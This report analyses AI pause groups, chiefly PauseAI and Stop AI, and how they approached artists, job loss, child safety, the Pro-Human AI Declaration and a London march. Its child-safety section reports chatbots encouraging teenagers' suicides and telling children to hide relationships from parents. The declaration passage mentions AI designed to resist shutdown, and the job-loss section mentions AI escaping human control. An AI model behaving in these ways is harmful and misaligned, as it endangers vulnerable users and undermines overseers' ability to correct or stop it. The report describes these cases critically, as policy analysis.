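### What artists asked for themselves

The largest of the artists' own appeals was a one-sentence statement from October 2024. The composer Ed Newton-Rex wrote it after resigning in 2023 from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He had objected to the company training AI on copyrighted work for free under "fair use", the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In the statement, he wrote that the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI is a "major, unjust threat" to the livelihoods of the people who made them and "must not be permitted".

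Newton-Rex published a statement opposing the unlicensed use of creative works to train AI on 22 October 2024, with 10,000 signatures. McKay counted over 13,000 in *Thousands of Artists Sign Statement Opposing Unlicensed Use of Their Work*. Farfan (2024) reported in *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* that the total had passed 25,000 by 24 October. The signatories included Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, the actor Kevin Bacon and Thom Yorke of Radiohead. Anyone could sign, and some academics did, so the total isn't a count of artists alone, but it shows how quickly a simple demand could spread among creative workers.

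The objection in the statement is only to "unlicensed" use, so it doesn't apply to a company that buys licences for everything it trains on, however powerful the model. Neither Newton-Rex nor Tim Flach, the president of Britain's Association of Photographers, was asking technology companies to stop training models. Flach told Farfan that he wanted them to "seek permission and pay compensation".

In Britain, the dispute then turned to a government proposal to let AI companies take work from artists, musicians and publishers unless the owners refused. Newton-Rex objected that most of the people affected wouldn't know they had to do anything (The Art Newspaper, 2024). In February 2025, over 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Cat Stevens, released a silent album to protest the proposed changes to the law (OECD, *British Musicians Protest AI Training Copyright Revisions*, 2025). Celebrities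 at the Brit Awards posed in front of a banner reading "Don't let AI steal our music" (Copyright Alliance, *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft*).

An Australian campaign, Stop AI Theft, has a similar basis. Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026) describes harms that have already happened. Voice actors said someone had cloned their voices without their knowledge, journalists said AI-generated news sites had plagiarised their reports, and Indigenous activists complained about people using AI to produce and sell fake Indigenous art.

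The American campaign Stealing Isn't Innovation began in January 2026 with the support of more than 700 artists, including Scarlett Johansson and the band R.E.M. Its website recommends licensing and partnerships as "the responsible, ethical route", according to Engadget's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI*. Its organiser is the Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance that includes the Recording Industry Association of America, SAG-AFTRA and unions for professional athletes. The alliance wants licensing agreements, "a healthy enforcement environment" and a right for artists to opt out of AI training, according to The Verge's *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future* (2026).

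The opt-out resembles the British plan that Newton-Rex had attacked, but the two countries' existing laws differed. British law already limited copying without a licence to non-commercial purposes such as academic research, so an opt-out system would have taken protection away. In the United States, AI companies were claiming that fair use let them copy without permission, so a right to refuse would give American artists protection they couldn't count on before.

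Stealing Isn't Innovation argues that paying artists will help America stay ahead in AI, while PauseAI aims to stop countries and companies racing for that lead. The campaign's organisers warn that taking work without permission is "directly threatening America's AI superiority and international competitiveness". This is partly because, they say, unlicensed training fills the internet with poor material and risks "model collapse", in which AI models get worse because they learn from other models' output.

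### Why so few came

The obvious explanation is that artists wanted consent and payment, while PauseAI was offering a halt. This accounts well for the large organised campaigns, since a record company with a catalogue to license benefits financially when AI developers stay in business. Individual authors also had more to gain elsewhere, because a pause would not have paid them for the copying of their books. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) notes that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. The lead plaintiff, Andrea Bartz, also signed up to Stealing Isn't Innovation.

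But the same explanation doesn't fit the Facebook group well. People who join a group named Artists Against Generative AI probably don't want to license their work to the companies that make it. Some also have less reason to hope for money from licensing. Two policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and Public Knowledge, argued that compulsory licensing would mainly benefit large rights holders and technology companies with the resources to negotiate. IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* replies that independent artists would do even worse with no right to refuse, and that collective licensing could help them. If this is correct, it is a reason to prefer licensing to free copying, but it doesn't mean the most hostile artists want licensing.

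PauseAI may have asked for too little to win over those artists, since its pause would leave existing image generators running. Stop AI has stayed tiny even though its written programme would ban AI-generated pictures altogether. Its size is only weak evidence against this explanation, because Stop AI is a local group known for blocking a company's gates, which would put off many people who liked its programme.

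PauseAI's copyright campaigns also count against the payment-and-consent explanation. If artists ignored the group only because it made the wrong demand, campaigns about the right one should have done better, but apparently they didn't. Weak outreach explains this more easily. In September 2025, PauseAI had just over 600 members, fewer than the number of musicians on the silent album. Journalists covering copyright could interview a member of ABBA, and artists could join a campaign whose leaders knew their trade. PauseAI had little to add, and one shared post and a few press campaigns were unlikely to change that.

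Disbelief in AGI probably kept some people away. Gregory Kantor, an Oxford historian who signed the 2024 statement, told Farfan that he didn't expect AI to equal Picasso's painting or an Oxford professor's work on history. He worried instead that if AI took the routine jobs in which young artists and scholars learn their craft, there would be no next generation of great ones. Stealing Isn't Innovation's complaints about "AI slop" also suggest a machine that does poor work, whereas PauseAI warns of one that will soon outdo everybody. An artist could accept both, since a generator can be poor at art today and its successors dangerous later, but the two are hard to combine in a slogan. Disbelief explains little about the copyright campaigns themselves, though, because people can object to unpaid copying without believing in AGI.

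Artists may also have distrusted the activists. An essay on Schneier on Security, the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, attributes part of the talk of AI doom to a "tech elite" with great power over public debate, and connects it to effective altruism and the disgraced cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried. An artist who looked up the AI-safety community could also have found Matthew Barnett's *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. Barnett wrote that he sympathised with artists who would lose income, but that it would be a shame if humanity severely restricted nearly free, personalised entertainment. An artist who read that would probably doubt that the community was on her side. But the people running the Facebook group agreed to share PauseAI's material, so they can't have distrusted it very much. Their members may have felt differently, though the organiser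 doesn't report any hostile replies.

Weak outreach and competition from better-known campaigns seem to me the most likely reasons for the silence, because they require the fewest assumptions about what artists believe. The difference in demands would have mattered more if PauseAI had reached many more artists, because it would still have needed to persuade them that a limit on future models was worth their time when they could be fighting for control over their own work.

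In 2026, PauseAI returned to creative workers with a broader appeal about jobs. *AI is not just coming for your job* names designers and screenwriters among the people AI companies hope to replace. Chapters are collecting stories from creatives and trying to form coalitions with creative industries. This time the group asks only for a pause on the most dangerous systems until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. It doesn't ask for licences, royalties or a right to opt out. The page mentions extinction only after jobs, loans, medical diagnoses and bail, an order close to the one the organiser had given up on in 2025.

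## How did the groups campaign on job loss?

Stop AI and PauseAI both used job loss to lead into an argument about human extinction. Stop AI mentioned job loss in half a sentence of a press release. PauseAI built an international campaign on it in 2026, collecting personal stories, looking for partner organisations and emailing politicians. The best results PauseAI has published are modest ones from France. Technology layoffs in 2026 made the message timely, and at least one newspaper presented a march for a pause as a protest about jobs.

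### Stop AI's short version

On 24 July 2025, Stop AI announced a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco office under the headline "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" The group quoted OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and claimed that, according to experts, building it "threatens mass job loss and ultimately human extinction". Nearly all of the rest of the announcement was about extinction, and the group ended by demanding a permanent ban on AGI.

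OpenAI's definition is a good place to start, because the company can hardly dismiss its own words as alarmism. A machine that outperformed people at most paid work would put their jobs at risk, but employers would replace them only if the machine was also cheaper, customers accepted it and the law allowed it. DG Trésor, the economic department of the French finance ministry, separates jobs at risk from "AI-augmented" ones, where AI takes over some tasks and leaves workers more time for others.

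Stop AI doesn't explain how job loss would lead to extinction. It probably thinks the same machine could cause both, not that one would cause the other. A reader can easily accept one danger without the other, since a program can take over an office's work without being able to escape human control.

In its press release for the protest, the group also offers much more support for its claim about extinction than for its claim about mass job loss. It cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who, by the group's account, put the chance of AGI causing extinction at 19 percent, and it quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It gives no source, number or date for mass job loss.

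### PauseAI's longer version

PauseAI's 2026 campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", supplies some of the missing steps between job loss and loss of human control. Its argument starts with the companies' plans for work, moves to a loss of political influence and the handing of decisions to machines, and ends with humans losing control. An accountant, whose profession is on PauseAI's list of threatened jobs, could stop agreeing with the argument at any of these steps.

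PauseAI claims that AI companies are "explicitly racing to automate every job on the planet", and writes, "This is not speculation. It is the stated goal." Its main evidence is the same OpenAI sentence, which it calls the company's mission. The sentence is actually OpenAI's definition of AGI, as Stop AI correctly says, and "most economically valuable work" is less than every job. These exaggerations are small, but PauseAI relies heavily on the companies' own words.

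A company can fail to reach its stated goal, so the accountant could believe that OpenAI wants to automate her work and still doubt that it will manage to. PauseAI adds that the companies' leaders expect to succeed within a few years and are advertising this to investors. But people raising hundreds of billions of dollars have a strong motive to promise a lot, which is a reason to be careful with their forecasts.

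Next, PauseAI asks what kind of society would follow once workers "no longer have a seat at the table". Workers have influence partly because employers and governments need them. They can strike, and taxes on their wages fund much of the state. If machines did nearly all the work, people might keep the vote but lose much of their bargaining power. AI-safety researchers call this kind of slow loss of influence gradual disempowerment. This seems to me the strongest step in the argument, because it shows how job loss could lead to a loss of human control without any machine turning against people. But it holds only if a very large share of people lose their work. If AI replaced a third of accountants, the country would still depend on millions of other workers.

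PauseAI then objects that companies and public bodies are handing decisions about hiring, firing, loans, diagnoses and bail to "the same AI systems", which it says no one fully understands and no one is accountable for. Often the systems are different. Banks and courts were using statistical scoring programs long before ChatGPT, and a pause on frontier AI wouldn't affect those programs. Someone refused a loan might benefit more from a right to an explanation and an appeal to a human.

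PauseAI moves from job loss to extinction by saying that the companies want systems better than people in every domain, including building more powerful AI. It says that researchers admit they don't know how to control such systems, and that Nobel laureates and the most-cited AI scientists have warned that this could end in extinction. The accountant has to rely on experts here, because her work gives her no way to judge whether a machine could escape control. She may also think that tax software has no reason to try. PauseAI answers that the companies don't intend to stop at tax returns. That will persuade her if she already believed what PauseAI says about their goal, but it gives her no new reason to believe it if she doubted it.

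The last step is the demand for a pause until independent evaluators are satisfied. Even a perfectly safe system could take the accountant's job. If evaluators became convinced that a new model would never escape human control, the pause on it would end and her employer could buy it. The pause would have given her some time, possibly years, which could matter a great deal if she were close to retirement. PauseAI acknowledges this limit: "This is not a campaign to save any one job." It also objects to companies deploying systems that reshape the economy "without showing their work", but it doesn't say that evaluators could reject a model for putting people out of work.

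### Stories, emails and partners

The campaign revives the entry-point argument that one of PauseAI's organisers had dropped after the failure with artists. Da Rui and Fournes call employment an "accessible entry point" into a deeper conversation about catastrophic and existential risk, and they want it to reach people who don't already care about AI safety. They think much of the public may see AI safety as an abstract cause pursued on behalf of future generations. They expect the movement to grow faster once people see that it protects their own immediate interests, such as their pay, because movements of that kind have historically done better than those on behalf of others.

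PauseAI asks supporters to describe how AI is affecting their work, studies, healthcare or family, or what they fear will come next, and optionally to record a short video. Supporters can also write to an elected official with an online email builder and join a local chapter. The chapters were to take the stories to politicians, demand binding limits on frontier AI, and seek coalitions with unions, student groups, parents' associations, healthcare workers and creative industries.

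Unlike a 19 percent chance of extinction, a personal story gives a politician or journalist a particular person to think about. But these stories are poor evidence of how common job loss is, because people with a grievance are the most likely to write in. PauseAI also collects accounts of fears as well as events, so a large collection of testimonies could include few people who had lost work.

This was the federation's second coordinated campaign. The first, around the AI summit in India, involved twelve chapters and produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. For the jobs campaign, da Rui and Fournes give detailed results only for France, where the chapter, Pause IA, reported:

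- a public survey that *Le Monde* passed on to its readers;
- an opinion article in *Le Nouvel Obs*;
- an estimated 1,000 or more emails to selected decision-makers;
- simultaneous demonstrations in three cities;
- six partner organisations;
- more than seventy testimonies, which the chapter reused as campaign material.

The attention from two national publications is probably the most impressive of these, since PauseAI's copyright campaigns had struggled to get any. The number of emails doesn't show that the campaign reached many new people, though it may have. PauseAI France has a little over a hundred paying members, who could account for the whole total by sending about ten emails each, and the campaign's tool, Activoice, lets someone send a personalised email in under a minute.

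Da Rui and Fournes don't name the six partners, so it is unclear whether they brought in people who worry mainly about work, as a large trade union would, or people who probably agreed with PauseAI already, as another AI-safety group would. They also don't say how many of the people who gave testimony went on to join or came to worry about extinction, which is what an entry point is supposed to achieve. They chose France to illustrate what a strong chapter can do, and they were raising money at the time, so other chapters may well have achieved less.

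The campaign was meant to lead to a global day of action in the summer of 2026. Neither PauseAI's campaign page nor da Rui and Fournes's account includes a date, turnout or result, so it is unclear whether the day took place. Da Rui and Fournes wrote around June, after the French demonstrations. The big July march in San Francisco had a different organiser.

### Why the message suited 2026

PauseAI chose its subject at a good moment. Polls already ranked jobs well above extinction among people's worries about AI, and in early 2026 several well-known companies blamed AI for large cuts, or at least connected the two. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reported these:

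| Company | Cuts announced or planned | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | over 15,000 | about 20 percent |
| Amazon | 16,000 in January | about 10 percent of corporate staff, counting earlier rounds |
| Block | about 4,000 | 40 percent |
| Atlassian | about 1,600 | 10 percent |

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, called the trend "contested" even though it has some interest in showing that the technology is powerful. It cited a *Fortune* article arguing that companies exaggerate AI's part in routine layoffs to appeal to investors. That is plausible, because a chief executive who hired too many people a few years ago would much prefer to tell shareholders that the company has become more efficient.

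National statistics showed smaller losses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics identified 18 occupations in which AI was already reducing employment, including graphic designers, translators and paralegals, according to the French trade article *Des militants se mobilisent en vue d'une guerre contre l'IA*. Together they cover about 10 million jobs, and employment in them fell by 0.2 percent, or about 20,000 jobs, in the year to May 2025. That is not many more than Meta alone planned to cut. Software developers weren't on the list, and the Bureau expected demand for them to grow. However, these figures end before the layoffs of 2026. In March 2026, France's statistics office, Insee, reported in *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* that employment in computing was falling in both France and the United States.

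Young people starting a career may be in more trouble than those who already have a job. A Banque de France study, summarised in Alliancy's *Formation à l'IA*, compared occupations by their exposure to generative AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 8 percent in the least exposed. Accounts clerks, administrative staff and secretaries were among the most vulnerable.

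The gap is large, but the bank's economists did not conclude that AI was destroying jobs. A slowing economy, remote working and the technology industry's correction after the pandemic had also held back hiring. Fewer people were also leaving jobs in the exposed occupations, and companies that used AI heavily showed no statistically significant fall in total employment. The accountant probably still has her job, but her employer may be slower to hire a graduate when someone leaves. That harms the graduate, but it is far from machines doing everyone's work. The study came out in October, too late to explain the campaign's results in the spring.

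Economists' opinions also shifted. Clubic's *L'IA va-t-elle détruire plus d'emplois que la révolution industrielle ?* reported that more than 200 economists and researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and that it could cause large-scale job loss but also greatly raise living standards. The signatories included Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who had been fairly sceptical that AI would disrupt employment quickly. Clubic noted that the unemployment rate had not yet moved.

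PauseAI can cite these economists for the first part of its argument, but they don't share its conclusion. They asked for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI towards complementing human work. The French government's response was even further from a pause. Its September plan included €80 million for measures such as training employees, apprentices and jobseekers, and the economy minister also spoke of a tax credit for robots, according to Boursorama's *Le gouvernement annonce un plan pour faire prendre le tournant de l'IA* (2026).

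Workers can also demand a pause on AI in their own workplace. In September 2026, ten unions at France Travail, the French public employment service, called a strike. They wanted higher pay, and they wanted management to suspend every new AI project until the two sides had negotiated a collective agreement on AI's use and its effects on jobs (Imaz Press' *Les syndicats de France Travail appellent les agents à faire grève* (2026)). Winning would give the unions' members a say over the tools in their offices, but it would not stop companies such as OpenAI from training new frontier models.

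The recent layoffs also fit PauseAI's message better than its demand for a pause on stronger models. The Center for AI Safety attributed the rapid automation of software engineering to Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.4, which were already on sale. A pause would not take those tools away from employers.

### A jobs protest in San Francisco?

On 11 July 2026, about 400 people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stop the AI Race organised the march. Its leader, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. By his count, nearly 200 people had marched with the group in March, about half as many as in July.

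The Indian newspaper Financial Express (2026) presented the event largely as a protest about work. It opened its report by contrasting the AI boom with the thousands of technology workers losing their jobs, and said the marchers were condemning the "phasing out of the human workforce". It closed with a count from the tracking site Layoffs.fyi of more than 120,000 people laid off by 228 technology companies. That count covers layoffs in general, and the newspaper didn't say how many were due to AI.

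Stop the AI Race has one formal demand, which doesn't mention jobs. It wants the chief executive of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. Once they had all made the promise and could trust one another to keep it, they would all have to stop. "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop," Trazzi told the crowd. PauseAI instead wants governments to impose a pause by treaty, but neither plan would restore jobs that people have already lost.

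The nine signs that Financial Express quoted don't support its emphasis on job loss either. They included "AI is a weapon of mass destruction", "Survival over profits", "Stop slop" and "In a race off a cliff no one wins", and none mentioned jobs or layoffs. But marchers in a video that Reuters shared did complain of job cuts, along with rising rents, existential risk and damage to the environment. Most likely, people with different concerns joined a march whose demand was about frontier AI, and the reporter chose the concern that readers would recognise most easily.

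This kind of coverage gets a pause group into the news when people are anxious about work, but readers may learn about the layoffs and pay little attention to the group's demand. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined the march, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" and enjoyed its "goofy and polite" mood and its marching band. As they passed a baseball game, he reckoned that the great majority of the fans would agree more with the protest's argument than with the AI companies' aims. He may be right, but he was guessing, and fans who agreed might have been thinking of layoffs rather than a promise between chief executives.

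Jobs had a much smaller place in the organisers' next big event in France. Pause IA and Stop the AI Race called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy past the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty. Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* lists economic disruption among Pause IA's fears, alongside automated cyberattacks, mass disinformation and loss of control. In the call to march, which appears in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's activist listing *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, the organisers ask Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to agree to stop the AI arms race. The call doesn't mention jobs, and the event is listed under the environment and surveillance.

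## What part have child safety and other present harms played?

The pause groups have campaigned much less on child safety than on jobs. The Future of Life Institute, a richer ally, has emphasised child safety far more. In 2026 it organised a declaration that combines protections for children with a ban on superintelligence, and at least two PauseAI groups signed. The pause groups have mostly left campaigns on data centres, deepfakes and weapons to others.

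### Two boys and a control problem

PauseAI had run two coordinated international campaigns by mid-2026, and neither was about children, although the jobs campaign accommodates parents to some extent. Marchers in London have chanted about children, jobs and data, and local chapters may have done more on their own.

The clearest use of a child's case is in *The Story of AI Might Be This*, a January 2026 essay by Miller, the director of PauseAI UK. It opens with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who took his own life after talking for ten months to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers artificial companions. Miller argues that resilience will depend on how soon people have to start finding and dealing with AI's dangers before they cause harm. Setzer's death fits that argument well, since Character.AI restricted use by minors only after parents had sued. But Miller was writing for a research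 study on resilience, which few worried parents are likely to read.

In September 2025, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book on extinction that PauseAI held events around that month, made a similar connection. He pointed to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, as evidence of how hard AI is to control (Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025)). OpenAI presumably didn't want its chatbot to encourage a teenager's suicide. If a company can't reliably prevent that, Soares's readers may doubt that it could control a machine far more capable than its engineers.

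This is easier to connect to extinction than job loss is, because both dangers involve a machine doing something its makers didn't intend. But the people suing AI companies often blame the makers. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI directly. Its attorney general accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while concealing the risks, as Mackie (2026) reported in *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI*. If OpenAI knew about the problem and could have fixed it, Raine's death is evidence of negligence more than of a machine nobody can control. Someone who fears extinction has good reason to worry about negligent companies too, but a judge who finds negligence can order damages and safer products without restricting the next training run.

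### Grieving parents and politicians of both parties

Campaigners on child safety can point to named victims whose families can speak for them, which campaigners on extinction can't do. Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that ChatGPT had spent months "coaching" his son towards suicide (Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, are suing Character.AI. Mackie writes that their daughter confided suicidal feelings to a chatbot 55 times and that it never directed her to crisis support.

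These cases don't show how often chatbots contribute to a child's death, and a lawsuit is one side's account. Still, many parents can imagine the situation. A 2025 Pew survey that Mackie cites found that nearly two-thirds of American teenagers use AI chatbots, and three in ten use them every day.

Child safety also has support in both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, published a plan called *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*. It cites 50 hours of tests by the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, in which chatbots routinely told testers posing as children to keep the relationship secret from their parents. But support in both parties doesn't guarantee a law. Dozens of federal bills on social media have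 failed, and Donald Trump has threatened states that regulate AI, as Kang reported in *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety*.

Kang's report also suggests why a pause group might struggle to recruit these parents. When Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, told her story on a video call, most of the others on the call were parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths. Those parents already had advocacy groups and years of lobbying experience, and they took up AI as well. The two sets of parents now go to congressional hearings and state legislatures together. PauseAI had a similar problem with copyright because artists had better-known campaigns to join.

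A pause group would also have to be very open about its motives, because bereaved parents would have particular reason to resent someone who used their child's death to raise a different fear.

### Why child safety rarely means a halt

Suppose a father finds that his daughter has been confiding in a chatbot every night. He wants the conversations to stop, or at least the chatbot to refer her to a person when she is in danger. Age checks, parental controls or a better-designed product could do that without stopping the developer from training a stronger model.

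Most proposals are of this kind. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends a setting that parents turn on once per device. The device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is a child, and those with age-restricted content would have to block the child. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, prefers this to making chatbots collect more personal information. California law requires companion chatbots to remind children every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Companies can also resolve individual complaints with money, and Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and other parents on undisclosed terms.

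Many campaigners want children to keep some of the technology's benefits. Mackie cites a review of 51 studies that found large improvements in learning when pupils used AI in structured educational settings. In July 2026, the children's charity 5Rights coordinated an appeal by more than 100 organisations for safety testing before companies deploy AI that affects children. The charity's director said children "aren't asking us to block AI innovation" (Biometric Update's *Pressure grows for AI regulation focused on children's safety*). She wanted governments to change the commercial incentives that produce unsafe systems.

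Some of the demands are for a halt, but to sales or use rather than development. The American advocacy group Fairplay wants a five-year pause on AI in schools as part of its campaign *Childhood Made by Humans*. In November 2026, 52 British MPs and peers asked for AI chatbot toys to come off sale until their manufacturers prove them safe, much as PauseAI puts the burden of proof on the developers of frontier AI. According to *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026), one toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. But taking the toys off sale would not stop the company that built the underlying model from training its successor.

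### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, tried to combine the two kinds of demand. It convened a coalition that wrote 33 principles over several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans in January 2026. The Institute released them on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

The signatories ask for several protections that concern children:

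- companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI, or stunt their physical, mental or social growth;
- chatbots must undergo testing before deployment, "like drugs", for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts;
- executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children should face criminal penalties.

They want governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. They would require powerful systems to have an off-switch, and would ban designing AI to copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. Some highly autonomous systems would need an independent review before development begins.

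This resembles PauseAI's position in that both would lift the prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied, but it would stop considerably less. PauseAI's 2024 proposal covers any model more powerful than GPT-4, while the declaration includes no limit on computing power and no definition of superintelligence. A developer could keep training much stronger models and say that none was superintelligent yet. The declaration also contains no plan for a treaty.

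The unusually varied supporters included former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, teachers' and actors' unions, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Garcia also signed, as did Julianna Arnold, who leads Parents RISE! and lost her 17-year-old daughter. By May 2026, the list had more than 200 organisations, though some appeared twice and others were small businesses with no obvious connection to AI policy.

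The organisations that signed include "Pause AI" and PauseAI Spain. "Pause AI" is probably PauseAI US, since its director, Holly Elmore, gave "Pause AI" as her organisation when she signed as an individual. At least nine other people from PauseAI organisations signed, including chapter leaders in Australia, Germany, Romania and Spain. Stop AI is not among the organisations. It wants a permanent ban, so it may have objected to a prohibition that could end, or nobody may have asked it to sign.

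Signing takes little effort, and the pause groups' signatures don't show that they helped write the child-safety principles or campaigned on them afterwards. The Institute has put much more into the subject. Hardin's (2026) press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, quoted its president, Anthony Aguirre, who listed harm to children before job losses among the things AI companies had done or would do. The Institute was also spending up to $8 million on advertisements for AI regulation in five states, more than thirteen times what PauseAI reported spending in its first three years. In the same month, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from companion apps.

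Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Institute, has a strategic reason for this emphasis. He argues that child safety is the most viable source of political pressure for testing AI before release, and that legislators could later extend the tests to broader risks (TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*). This is the entry-point argument applied to laws, since legislators could expand the law Garcia helped to pass even if she never started worrying about superintelligence.

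Tegmark's plan seems to me more practical than hoping that parents will change their minds. A regulator that can refuse to approve a chatbot already has staff, procedures and legal powers, and a legislature would find it easier to add a test than to create all of those. A test before release protects children, who use the chatbot only after release. But a system capable of escaping its developers' control could do so earlier, during training or internal use. Preventing that would take something like the declaration's review before development, and teenagers' conversations with chatbots have little bearing on the case for such a review.

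The Institute's poll suggests that voters like both parts of the declaration. Of 1,004 likely voters, 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But the organisation promoting the principles designed the survey, and people chose between opposing statements, as Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) explains. Their choices don't show whether they care as much about banning superintelligence as about protecting children.

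### Data centres, deepfakes and weapons

Opponents of data centres have had more success than pause campaigners. In June 2026, the New York State Assembly passed what could become the first statewide moratorium on large new data centres in the United States, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026). Even so, PauseAI's Australian chapter was declining to take up the issue around the same time. The chapter loses some possible recruits as a result, but it also keeps members out of disputes over water and electricity in which they may not agree with the protesters.

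The larger organisations again acted first on deepfakes. The Future of Life Institute launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024 with partners that included SAG-AFTRA and women's rights groups, as it describes in *Combatting Deepfakes*. More than 850 people signed an open letter that month calling on governments to make deepfake child pornography a crime and to require developers to prevent such uses of their products (Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024)). ControlAI, a professional advocacy group that also campaigns against superintelligence, claims in *Campaign against Deepfakes* that 64 British legislators backed its proposals and that most of its allies came from outside the field of AI risk.

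A similar number of British politicians backed PauseAI UK's 2025 letter to Google DeepMind. The requests were different, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that deepfakes were a much easier way to get politicians' support. That summer, the PauseAI organiser who had given up on artists also declined to open with deepfakes. Stop AI, by contrast, had proposed a ban on all AI-generated media, including deepfakes.

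Autonomous weapons became a major public dispute just as the declaration came out. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its AI in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, because it thought the technology wasn't reliable enough. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and later reached an agreement with OpenAI that allows such use. The two PauseAI groups that signed the declaration in 2026 endorsed a rule against designing AI that can control weapons of mass destruction and a general principle that humans must remain in control, but the declaration doesn't specifically ban conventional autonomous weapons such as drones.

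## Have labor and AI-ethics groups joined the pause campaigns?

Artists, unions and civic groups have marched beside pause groups or signed some of the same documents, but no union or AI-ethics institute appears to have made a pause on frontier AI one of its main demands. The best evidence comes from a march in London in February 2026 and a walkout across the United States that October.

Support can take four forms, some requiring much more commitment than others. An illustrator angry about image generators might attend one march. Her union might endorse a statement, which takes little more than an email, or formally partner in an event, lending its name and perhaps some staff. Or she might join a pause group and still attend its meetings a year later. Lasting membership would be the best evidence that the wider appeals worked, but it is also the hardest to find.

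### The London march of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. The marchers started at OpenAI's office and walked through the streets around King's Cross station, briefly stopping traffic on a main road. They finished with an "assembly", where they discussed their fears about AI in small groups. Transformer called the march the biggest AI protest Britain had seen.

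Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, founded Pull the Plug in late 2025 with Frieda Lurken, who had helped start Extinction Rebellion. The group wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how companies may develop AI. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and agree on recommendations. This differs from PauseAI's demand because an assembly could vote to halt frontier training, allow it under conditions or let it continue. The discussion at the end of the march was like a small citizens' assembly, though Transformer doesn't mention any vote or shared conclusion.

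The speakers, like the organisers, were a mixed group. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, and its organising director, Irina Tavera, also warned about autonomous weapons. She compared the present to the early days of nuclear weapons and argued that countries can choose to cooperate. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about the power of large companies and hardly mentioned AI.

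Many people in the crowd worried about data centres and their water use. Global Action Plan, which coordinated several demonstrations against data centres that weekend, supported the march. Other marchers thought people mostly used AI for frivolous things such as making memes. One man with a master's degree in computational intelligence feared extinction, although he doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe.

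Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come together. They said AI companies were scraping their work and replacing them, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything." PauseAI's copyright campaigns had failed to attract people like them, so their presence is a small success. It is unclear whether PauseAI, Pull the Plug or a friend had invited them.

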